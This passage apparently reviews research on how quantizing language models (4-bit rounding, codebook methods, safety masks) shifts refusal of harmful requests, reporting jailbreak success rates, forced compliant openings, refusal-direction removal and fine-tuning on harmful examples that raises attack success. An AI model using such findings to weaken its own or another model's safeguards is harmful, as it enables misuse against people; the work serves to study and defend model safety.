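Kaya's November 2026 study directly tests whether the pattern of the error matters. It covers three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Its main 4-bit format takes weights in groups of 64 and rounds each to the nearest allowed value. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them.

In the *forced start* setting, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it must continue. These tokens come from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. In the *free start* setting, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the reply from the beginning. A judge model then decides whether the reply did what the prompt asked.

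Individual labels are too unstable for a simple comparison. Even 8-bit rounding flips some of them, though it moves the overall rates by no more than 1.2 points. Running the same full-precision weights twice on 100 prompts gave identical text, but after rounding to 8 bits, only 7% to 35% of the forced-start replies, depending on the model, still matched the original word for word. The models always picked the most likely token, so a tiny change could alter one early word and therefore the rest of the reply.

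The 8-bit build therefore serves as a baseline for how much relabelling to expect from a change with no net effect. Bias tests show the same pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, evaluated 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses could switch between biased and unbiased without changing the total score.

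Giving both builds the same prompts makes a net shift easier to detect, because only the prompts on which they differ carry information. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative bound on the smallest shift that such a test can reliably find:

δ ≤ (z₁ + z₂) × √(ρ/m)

Here m is the number of prompts, ρ is the share on which the two builds disagree, and z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8 for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's two builds disagreed on 18% of the 562 prompts, so the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is 5.0 percentage points. With 100 prompts it would be 11.9 points, so a small audit could easily miss a shift like the one Kaya found.

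### Two shifts in opposite directions

When each was given the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. By the judge's ratings, the rates were 24.2% and 18.0%, a difference of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The other two models showed no significant change.

Human labels gave a much larger figure for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points, but with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya hand-labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had rated neither reply harmful. Each of the 25 represents about 16 prompts, so a single label can move the estimate by almost three points. The direction is better established, because among the 101 pairs in which the judge had rated only one reply harmful, only the 4-bit reply was labelled harmful by hand in 34 and only the original model's reply in 9.

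Llama-3.2-3B instead changed when its replies had no forced opening. It fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points, while the 8-bit build showed no significant change. The 4-bit build also refused more of the harmless jailbreak-style requests (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The drop disappeared when Kaya forced the replies to the jailbreak prompts to begin "Sure, here is", so it seems to depend on the model writing its own opening.

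The Qwen3-4B results show that small samples can be misleading. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

General loss of ability doesn't explain these results. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood on ordinary text at 4 bits but had the largest free-start shift. Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, than in any other usable build, but its forced-start behaviour didn't change.

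### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

Rounding pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal. Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would do this, which would make the direction a property of the model. Kaya took the real rounding error E of each matrix and built full-precision models with altered versions of it. The mirrored error is −E. The shuffled errors rearrange E within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian errors replace it with random noise that has the same size in every row. Other builds used half and twice the real error. A control build that added the unaltered error to the original weights, W + E, reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points.

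| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: shift in points | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: shift in points | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Half | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155–0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066–0.069 |
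| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138–0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061–0.067 |

A positive shift means more compliance, and the likelihood loss is in nats (natural-log units) per token. The six random errors shift compliance by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. The shift from the real rounding error is 5.8 points higher than that average in Qwen and 9.1 points lower in Llama.

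Mirroring the rounding error separates its first-order effect, which reverses with the error's sign, from effects that don't. Half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts is the part that reverses, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. These are −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and 4.6 and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, so most of each shift behaves as the inner product predicts. Neither mirrored build by itself differs significantly from the original, but the part that reverses is clearly different from zero in both models.

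Scaling the rounding error gives a consistent result. As the error goes from its mirror image (the same size with the sign reversed) to twice its real size, compliance changes almost linearly, rising by 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Likelihood responds to the error differently from refusal. It falls whichever sign the error has, and in Qwen2.5-3B halving the error made the drop 4.4 times smaller. This is roughly what happens near a minimum, where damage grows with the square of the error. The reference text was the original model's own replies, which few changes to the weights could make more likely. As the error gets smaller, the drop in likelihood therefore shrinks much faster than the shift in refusal. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often, but it had lost only 0.005 nats per token, a rise in perplexity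 of about half a percent, which would probably pass a perplexity check.

These controls don't settle whether rounding errors are special. Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", meaning that they depend on the particular error and not only on its size. But the six random results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, some of it sampling noise, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their mean, so the real error could be just one more draw from a wide distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real build is nearly three standard deviations from the mean, which is better evidence of a systematic effect, though still from six draws. The shuffled builds also aren't independent of the real one, because shuffling within a group preserves the group's total error. In Llama-3.2-3B, their average shift is −4.8 points, almost half the real shift.

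Ordinary accuracy also depends on the pattern of the error. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares 4-bit rounding with noise of equal power in two small models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 61.8% of questions correctly after rounding and 50.0% with noise. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.1% after rounding and 38.6% and 33.4% with two draws of noise, so the two noisy versions differed more from each other than either did from the rounded one.

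*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that even generic noise may degrade safety. Kaya's results support a weaker claim for noise the size of a 4-bit rounding error: it can shift refusal by several points, but is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Much heavier noise may be different, because the terms that keep their sign when the error is reversed grow faster with the size of the error than the first-order term does.

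### Other quantizers

If the pattern of the error matters, two tools that round to the same number of bits can affect the same model differently. Kaya found this repeatedly. AWQ moved Qwen2.5-3B's rate by 4.8 points, close to the default build, but barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). GPTQ moved Llama-3.2-3B's rate by −5.2 points and ruined Qwen2.5-3B's text.

Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model. The estimates were −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, both opposite in sign to the default build's. Q4_K_M uses slightly more storage than the default (5.0 bits per weight against 4.5), but another 5.0-bit format did shift Qwen2.5-3B, by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed the labels on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, about equally often in each direction. These results are consistent with the small changes Kadadekar measured for Q4_K_M,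 and they make it less surprising that audits of different builds disagree.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between GPTQ's error and the default error is typically 0.32, so to first order GPTQ should produce roughly a third of the default shift, which is compatible with its −5.2. MXFP4 reduced compliance by 16 points, more than the default did, even though the cosine between its error and the default error is only 0.07. Its shift must therefore come almost entirely from parts of its error that the default error lacks. The two unrelated errors could both have reduced compliance by coincidence, or Llama-3.2-3B could be somewhat easier to push towards refusal.

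### Does the error act through the refusal direction?

The refusal direction is the obvious place to look for the mechanism. For each build, Kaya projected the model's state at the start of its reply onto the original model's refusal direction. A build that complies more should have a lower projection.

In Qwen2.5-3B, projection and compliance were not significantly correlated across 15 builds. Some of the results do seem to fit a link between the two. Under a forced start, the 4-bit build lowered the projection by 0.80, the half-size error by 0.36 and the doubled error by 2.16, while the mirrored error raised it by 0.13. But a Gaussian build lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit build lowered the projection by 1.42 without significantly changing behaviour.

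In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was in the expected direction and barely significant (ρ = −0.54, p = 0.047). However, doubling the error reduced compliance the most but moved the projection opposite to the expected direction. Under a forced start, the 4-bit build behaved like the original, yet its projection rose almost as much as in the free start.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives more support for this measure, though it concerns the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, not the weights. It reports that the quantization error projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction in one model than in another with a different pattern of failure. Kaya's test is harder than this comparison between two models, because the projection has to identify which builds of one model change behaviour, and so far it can't. A single projection measured at the start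 of a reply may miss later steps, or effects of the error on parts of the network that don't act through this direction.

### What this means for a safety mask

Since the first-order change is a sum over weights, a mask splits it in two:

Σ Gᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ = (sum over protected weights) + (sum over all other weights)

Keeping the protected weights at full precision removes the change in refusal margin caused by rounding them. It leaves the change caused by rounding the other weights, at least if the quantizer rounds those as it would have done anyway. The two changes can have opposite signs, so protecting the right weights perfectly can make a particular build less safe. For example, if rounding the protected weights would raise the margin by 5 and rounding the others would lower it by 8, rounding everything lowers the margin by 3, while keeping the protected weights at full precision lowers it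 by 8.

A mask should still help on average if it covers the weights with large gradients. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the typical shift is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over all rounded weights. Masking the weights that account for half of that sum reduces the typical shift by 29%, and masking those that account for 90% reduces it by 68%. The remaining weights matter because there are so many of them. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of builds that kept refusing and builds that stopped, so the size of the error in critical units isn't enough to predict the outcome.

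It is uncertain how far these results apply to other models. Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and tested the altered errors in only one setting for each of the two models that shifted. Kaya alone supplied the human labels, and most other results depend on a judge that undercounted harm where human labels were available to check it. The study also does not trace either shift to particular layers, because every build changed all the quantized matrices at once.

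The same method could test a mask directly by adding E only at the masked positions in one build and only at the remaining positions in another. If the effect is mainly first-order, the two builds' shifts should roughly add up to the shift of the fully rounded model, and their relative sizes would show how much of that shift the mask could have prevented.

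## How safe are models compressed with codebooks?

Researchers have tested refusal far less often after vector quantization than after scalar rounding. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares two codebook methods, AQLM and QuIP#, with two scalar ones. The figures below come from the February 2025 version, which covers 24 settings. A later version extends the study to 66 quantized variants.

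### A harder set of questions

Kharinaev and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they class as unaligned. They used two scalar methods at 4 bits, AWQ and QUIK, though QUIK keeps the most influential weights at 16 bits. They also used two codebook methods, QuIP# at 4 and 2 bits and AQLM at 2 bits. For comparison, they included a full-precision Llama with its refusal direction removed.

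Their questions came from XSafety, which has 2,800 in English across 14 scenarios such as crime, insults and mental health. Some were vague enough to allow several reasonable answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o ten times per question how likely it was to deflect or refuse, on a scale from 0 to 100. They dropped every question that averaged below 50 and reviewed the rest by hand, leaving 1,067 questions that they call OpenSafetyMini. A judge model, Gemma 2 27B, checked each reply for coherence and labelled it safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error. When human raters agreed on a reply, the judge matched them 92% of the time.

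The table also gives scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Build | Llama, safe replies | Mistral, safe replies | Llama, SafetyBench | Mistral, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1% | 84.8% | 73.9% | 68.7% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 62.2% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
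| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% | 59.8% | 65.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.3% | – | 73.9% | – |

With about a thousand questions, a gap of less than about three points could easily be chance. On Llama, 2-bit AQLM was therefore about as safe as 4-bit AWQ, and it was 4.6 points safer than 4-bit QuIP#. QuIP# was no safer at 4 bits than at 2, as the two versions differed by only two replies.

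The safety ranking changes on Mistral, where QUIK falls from first among the compressed builds to second last and 4-bit QuIP# scores slightly higher than AQLM. The difference between QuIP# and AQLM could be due to chance on OpenSafetyMini but is clearer on the full XSafety set (89.8% against 87.5%). In both models, AQLM is safer than QuIP# at 2 bits, and no codebook build is safer than AWQ.

Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that the weights QUIK keeps at 16 bits may have preserved Llama's safety. They didn't preserve Mistral's. Its QUIK build gave 8.4 points fewer safe replies, and its accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents, fell from 71.8% to 51.9%. QUIK doesn't choose these weights for their role in refusal, so this isn't a test of a safety mask, but it does show that exempting influential weights from quantization doesn't always preserve safety.

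The 2-bit losses look more serious on some sets of questions than on others. On OpenSafetyMini, removing Llama's refusal direction lowered the score by 29.8 points, and 2-bit QuIP# lowered it by 8.8, less than a third as much. On XSafety, the same changes lowered the score by 10.4 and 8.7 points. Many XSafety questions evidently don't depend much on refusal, so other kinds of damage account for more of the total loss.

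### Unsafe replies and broken ones

Five raters with degrees in linguistics read replies from four versions of Llama. These were the original, one with its refusal direction removed, one quantized to 4 bits with QUIK, and one quantized to 2 bits with QuIP#. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

Human raters labeled 90.6% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 78.8% for 2-bit QuIP#. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and errors (gibberish or repeated text) rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. About half of the 11.8-point drop in safe replies came from more unsafe replies, and nearly all the rest came from errors. Refusal did weaken, because the unsafe share still rose from 7.5% to 14.6% when errors were excluded. The judge model's safety score was 5.4 points higher than the human raters' for the 2-bit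 model and 2.5 points higher for the original. Nobody rated AQLM or 4-bit QuIP# by hand, so it is unclear how much of their losses also came from errors.

SafetyBench also separates ability from refusal. Its score depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can do well without being able to write a coherent sentence. Both codebook methods lowered the score, with AQLM down 14.1 points on Llama and 2.8 on Mistral. Most of this drop is probably lost knowledge, because removing Llama's refusal direction did not change its average. In the illegal activities category, however, the Llama without its refusal direction scored 70.5%, compared with 46.4% for the original, and every quantized Llama also scored higher than the original. A multiple-choice safety score can evidently rise as refusal weakens. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) scores moral reasoning and social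 bias by likelihood, but refusal from free text.

These tests also lack harmless requests, so AQLM's good result on Llama could partly reflect over-refusal. It is hard to predict whether compression will increase or reduce over-refusal, since Kaya found that after 4-bit rounding Qwen3-4B refused fewer harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while Llama-3.2-3B refused more.

### Why did 2-bit AQLM beat 4-bit QuIP# on Llama?

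AQLM learns its codebooks from calibration text, while QuIP# rotates the weights and uses a fixed codebook. The two methods also run on different software.

If learned codebooks were the reason, AQLM should score higher than QuIP# at equal bits. It did, by 4.8 points on Llama and 7.8 on Mistral. But learned codebooks don't explain why QuIP# didn't improve on Llama with two extra bits per weight, which in theory allow a mean squared error 16 times smaller. On Mistral, the extra bits raised QuIP#'s score by 9.4 points, enough to match or exceed AQLM's.

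Rotation is a weaker candidate, since it can affect safety only through the rounding error. On Mistral, 4-bit QuIP# lost 1.3 points on XSafety, about the same as AWQ's 1.2, so rotation doesn't always make safety worse. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) tested additive codebooks like AQLM's with and without what appears to be a Hadamard rotation. Accuracy was slightly higher with the rotation in most comparisons, for example 43.5% against 42.0% for a small Qwen model with three codebooks. These results measure ability rather than refusal, but they give no reason to suspect rotation.

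A fault in the QuIP# build of Llama would fit the pattern better. 4-bit QuIP# lowered Llama's SafetyBench score by 10.6 points and Mistral's by 2.8, while 4-bit AWQ lowered Llama's by 1.4. But the QuIP# build of Llama answered 66.6% of the HotPotQA questions correctly, close to the original's 68.4%, so it wasn't obviously broken. One good score doesn't rule out a fault, though, since Prejzner's incoherent 2-bit Polish model still scored 62.9% on a multiple-choice test.

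The unsafe QuIP# result could also be due to chance. Kharinaev and colleagues report only one build for each setting, and in Kaya's experiments, particular 4-bit rounding errors could move refusal by several points either way. QuIP#'s rotation is random, so rerunning it with ten seeds would give ten different rounding errors at the same precision. If all ten builds were equally unsafe, that would rule out chance, and a second implementation could then be used to test for a fault.

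The existing data show that the number of bits alone doesn't determine safety, and they are evidence against rotation as a general cause of safety loss. They don't show whether the difference in refusal comes from a learned codebook or from a faulty or unlucky QuIP# build, so this comparison is not enough to conclude that AQLM preserves refusal better than 4-bit codebooks in general.

### The text used for tuning

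A codebook that learns from data can also learn harmful behavior from it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with AQLM, using three kinds of tuning data: ordinary conversations from UltraChat, harmful instructions with harmful answers, and examples that contain nothing explicitly harmful but train the model to obey. It then measured attack success on AdvBench. It also fine-tuned the full-precision models on the last two kinds of data, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the data from the effect of compression.

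| Tuning data | Llama, 16 bits | Llama, AQLM 4 bits | Gemma, 16 bits | Gemma, AQLM 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | – | 9.2% | – |
| Ordinary conversations | – | 18.5% | – | 25.3% |
| 10 obedience examples | 68.2% | 75.5% | 59.1% | 69.9% |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 77.4% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.0% | 80.5% | 68.9% | 65.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.3% | 81.9% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

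After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama fulfilled about three quarters of harmful requests. Most of that comes from the fine-tuning, since the full-precision model also rose from almost zero to 50% or more. Compression added 27 points after ten harmful examples and almost nothing after fifty. In Gemma, the AQLM version was slightly safer than the full-precision one after fifty or a hundred examples. The rows are harder to compare with each other because Chen and colleagues tested the obedience-trained models with a system prompt that demanded absolute obedience, and the others with a milder one ("Make sure you always execute users' instructions").

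Some numbers in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables. For example, the 4-bit Gemma is at 67.3% after harmful tuning in the text but 55.4% in the table. The overall pattern is the same with either number.

The size of the jump suggests that these models learned from the answers in the examples. AQLM's standard tuning only adjusts the codebooks to reproduce the original model's outputs, so it is unlikely to make the model start complying. Chen and colleagues, however, describe fine-tuning for five passes over the harmful examples. The danger is therefore greater when someone uses the tuning step to teach the model new answers than when harmful text merely turns up in the calibration data.

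The ordinary conversations are more relevant to honest users, but the test that used them lacks a full-precision control. Comparing bit widths gives indirect evidence of the effect of compression. With this data, attack success on Llama was 17.1% at 8 bits, 18.5% at 4, 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2. An 8-bit model is normally almost identical to its original, so most of the 17.1% probably comes from the tuning or the system prompt. The 23-point rise between 8 and 2 bits is a better estimate of the harm from coarser codebooks.

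### Are codebooks the safest choice at 2 bits?

Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization gives the safest results at 2 bits, but both of their 2-bit methods use codebooks, so they had no scalar rival to beat. Chen and colleagues did include one. Attack success for AWQ was 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2, almost the same as for AQLM each time. (They also report 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ, but under an attack that searches over sampling settings, so that figure can't be compared with AQLM's 18.5%.)

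Equal attack success doesn't mean the two methods are equally usable. Chen and colleagues report attack success for the 2-bit builds but don't measure ability, and scalar models often stop working at 2 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) rounded Llama-3.1-8B and three other models with GPTQ and found that at 2 bits they "universally fail" to recall facts. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit Qwen3 models, quantized in a similar way, often fail to find a line of reasoning or to commit to an answer. A fair comparison would have to use builds of similar ability, and at 2 bits there may be no scalar build good enough to match.

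Ordinary users are most likely to meet 2-bit codebook files in the lattice-based formats of llama.cpp, the program behind the GGUF file format. Prejzner compared a QuIP# version of the Polish model with a version in one of these formats, IQ2_XXS, on 23 tasks, none of which measured refusal. The QuIP# version averaged 60.49 and the IQ2_XXS version averaged 60.43. QuIP# won 12 tasks, IQ2_XXS won 8, and 3 were ties. QuIP# led by 3.6 points on the one task about emotional intelligence.

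Kadadekar's large safety audit doesn't fill the gap. Chimeraforge's *technical report 142*, which appears to describe the same builds, lists six compressed GGUF levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, all scalar. The small changes in refusal that Kadadekar found for Q4_K_M therefore can't be assumed to hold for the lattice formats. The evidence is thin partly because public 2-bit versions of newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 are scarce, according to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, which leaves QuIP# for future work.

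### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a safety mask with a codebook quantizer. Al Hakim and colleagues come closest, but they used their masks with scalar methods such as AWQ and GPTQ. Chen and colleagues say their repair method, which updates only safety-critical weights, can start from a model compressed with AQLM, a codebook quantizer, but they report separate results only for starting models in other formats.

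AQLM would be the easiest place to begin, because it doesn't rotate the weights and the mask's positions stay valid. Researchers could find a 3% safety mask in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantize the whole model to 2 bits, and then compare these builds:

1. The quantized model as it is.
2. The same model with the original 16-bit values restored at the masked positions and every index and codeword left alone.
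3. The same again, but with a random mask that has as many positions in each row and weights of similar size.
4. A model quantized afresh, in which AQLM ignores the masked positions when it chooses codewords.
5. An unmasked 3-bit AQLM model.

If build 2 refuses more harmful requests than build 3 without being more capable in general, the mask has protected something specific to safety. Build 4 shows whether no longer fitting the codebook to the masked weights helps further or disrupts the weights around them. Build 5 is included because storing a scattered 3% mask takes about one extra bit per weight, and a developer might do better to use that bit on the whole model.

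The test would need harmless prompts and new harmful prompts that were not used to find the mask, and people would have to read a sample of the replies to catch gibberish. It would also need many prompts. If two builds disagree on 20% of prompts, the bound used in Kaya's comparison gives a smallest detectable shift of 3.8 points for 1,067 prompts. Llama lost only 4.0 points on OpenSafetyMini under AQLM, so a mask that recovered half of the loss would probably go undetected. With 4,000 prompts, the limit falls to 2.0 points. Mistral lost 6.9 points under AQLM, so an effect would be easier to detect, although a model with little safety training may also have less for a mask to protect.

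## Does shielding the critical weights from quantization preserve safety?

Two research teams have kept selected weights at 16 bits while rounding the rest of the model with a scalar quantizer. Al Hakim and colleagues call their method Critical Weight Protection. Chen and colleagues tested the idea as one variant of Q-resafe, their method for repairing quantized models. Both teams report safer models than plain 4-bit rounding produces, but neither compared its selection of weights with a random one of the same size. In their main experiments, both teams also kept so many weights at 16 bits that rounding the whole model to 8 bits would take less memory.

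### How Critical Weight Protection scores a weight

The score combines four squared gradients for each weight, each averaged over 128 examples. The fairness gradient comes from StereoSet, which pairs a stereotyped completion of a sentence with an anti-stereotyped one. Its loss is the gap between how surprising the model finds the two. The safety gradient comes from AdvBench. The other two measure general ability, one on Wikipedia text and one on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers. If I is the average squared gradient on a dataset, then

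score = (I_fairness − β × I_Wikipedia) + (I_safety − β × I_Dolly)

In the main experiments, β is 1. The 60% of weights with the highest scores stay at 16 bits, and AWQ quantizes the rest to 4 bits.

The paper describes the safety loss only as "a cross-entropy loss on the AdvBench dataset". AdvBench's target answers are compliant openings such as "Sure, here is". Unless the team replaced them with refusals, the safety gradient measures how much each weight matters for starting to comply.

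The subtraction is a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues subtracted utility weights to damage refusal without damaging anything else, but a weight that matters for both refusal and general ability needs shielding as much as any other. Suppose one weight has a squared gradient of 5 on safety data and 6 on general data, and another has 0.02 and 0.01. With β = 1 their scores are −1 and 0.01, so the method would protect the second weight and round the first. But to first order, the same rounding error changes the safety loss about 16 times as much in the first weight as in the second (the square root of 5/0.02).

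It is also unclear how the mask interacts with AWQ. AWQ's rescaling changes squared gradients, so it can change how weights in different columns rank. The paper doesn't specify whether the team computed the scores before or after rescaling.

### Results on three models

Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on several sets of harmful requests. Do-Not-Answer has 939 requests. HEx-PHI has 300, and the researchers generated replies to each under 49 sampling settings and judged the worst one. MultiJail has 315 requests in each language, and a Gemini model labelled the replies safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence).

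| Model and build | HEx-PHI, attack success | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | Safe replies, English | Safe replies, Korean | Safe replies, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 9.3% | 5.4% | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma, AWQ | 8.7% | 8.0% | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemma, AWQ with mask | 9.3% | 6.6% | 92.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| Llama, original | 9.7% | 6.1% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
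| Llama, AWQ | 9.0% | 6.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama, AWQ with mask | 7.3% | 4.3% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen, original | 12.7% | 3.2% | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen, AWQ | 14.0% | 3.6% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen, AWQ with mask | 10.0% | 3.3% | 88.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

The masked build was safer than plain AWQ in 13 of these 15 comparisons. In English, however, plain AWQ did little damage for the mask to prevent. On HEx-PHI, it changed attack success by at most 1.3 points in any model and made two of the three models slightly safer. Attacks on that test succeeded on five fewer of the 300 prompts with the masked Llama than with its plain AWQ version, and on twelve fewer with the masked Qwen.

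The fairness results are similar in size. On StereoSet's combined measure of fluency and neutrality, Llama scored 66.3 originally, 65.8 with AWQ and 67.0 with the mask. The largest gain was in Gemma's ability to recognize toxic comments fairly across groups. AWQ lowered its score from 0.490 to 0.417 and the mask raised it to 0.481, but chance is 0.5, so the original and masked models both performed at about chance level.

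The masked Llama kept its general ability. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, it won 74.4% of comparisons, while the plain AWQ version won 72.1% and the original 66.8%. AlpacaEval uses ordinary English instructions, and none of the safety tests includes harmless requests that sound alarming, so these results can't show whether the masked model had begun to refuse such requests.

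### Why did Llama become so much safer in Korean?

Masking the critical weights from quantization did not preserve Llama's original behaviour, whatever caused the change. The share of safe replies rose from 15.2% in the original model to 66.1% in the masked model in Korean, and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic.

The original Llama scored low mostly because many of its replies were invalid. In Korean, 58.1% of its replies were invalid and 26.3% were unsafe. Plain AWQ raised the invalid share to 67.6% and lowered the unsafe share to 22.4%, so the share of safe replies fell because the model's Korean got worse. Similarly, in Arabic, unsafe replies fell from 21.4% to 11.1% and invalid ones rose from 46.0% to 63.8%.

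The paper doesn't separate the masked model's unsafe replies from its invalid ones. But if 66.1% of all its replies were safe, at most 33.9% were invalid, so the invalid share fell by at least 24 points. It is hard to see how keeping 60% of the weights and rounding the rest would make a model much more coherent in Korean than it was before.

The masked model may have answered in English with a stock refusal, which the judge would probably accept as safe. Or the runs may have differed in some other way, such as the prompt format or the software. The original model's results give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Its share of invalid Korean replies had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across three random seeds. If the 315 replies in each run varied independently, the standard deviation would be about 2.8 points, so some factor apparently affected whole runs at once.

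Rounding errors in the unprotected weights could also have made the model more likely to refuse, but the largest shift Kaya measured for a usable 4-bit build was 16 points, and the shift here is 51. Running the unrounded model through the masked build's code would show whether the code caused the shift. Reading a hundred of the Korean replies would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

### Would another mask have worked as well?

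Al Hakim and colleagues varied the mask size on Llama, but not in Korean or Arabic. They also replaced their score with SNIP.

| Share kept at 16 bits | HEx-PHI, their score | HEx-PHI, SNIP | Do-Not-Answer, their score | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| None (plain AWQ) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

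The paper concludes that its score works better than SNIP, but the safety results are split. SNIP had lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at every size, but higher attack success on HEx-PHI. The paper's score has a clearer advantage on fairness, which SNIP does not account for.

Shrinking the mask from 60% to 20% also made little difference. This could mean that the important weights are all in the top 20%, or equally that the choice of weights matters little. Only a random mask could distinguish the two. The masks also depend on the prompts used to find them, and a random mask would show how much this affects behaviour.

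The closest thing to a control is a mask built from an inverted fairness score, which protects weights that matter for general text but not for fairness. When this mask kept 60% of Gemma's weights exact, the StereoSet measure fell to 64.9, worse than both the original model (66.8) and plain AWQ (66.0), which rounds all the weights. This suggests that the choice of weights matters for fairness, at least in one model.

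The same thing happened on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, where Llama answered 75.9% of the questions correctly with plain AWQ but 73.7% to 74.0% with the 20% masks. With more than 11,000 questions, a two-point difference is unlikely to be chance. The errors in different weights may have partly cancelled until the mask removed some of them, which is consistent with the first-order argument. Alternatively, exempting weights may have changed how AWQ chose its scales.

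### How much memory does a mask take?

If a share k of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest take 4, the average is

16k + 4(1 − k) = 4 + 12k bits per weight

The file also has to record which weights are protected. The simplest way is a bitmap, which uses one bit for every weight. If less than about 6% of the weights are protected, a list with 16 bits for each protected position is smaller. The table leaves out the scales that both 4-bit and 8-bit formats store. For a model with 8 billion weights, the number of bits per weight equals the file size in gigabytes.

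| Build | Values only | With positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| 60% mask | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| 40% mask | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Uniform 8 bits | 8 | 8 |
| 20% mask | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 3% mask | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Uniform 4 bits | 4 | 4 |

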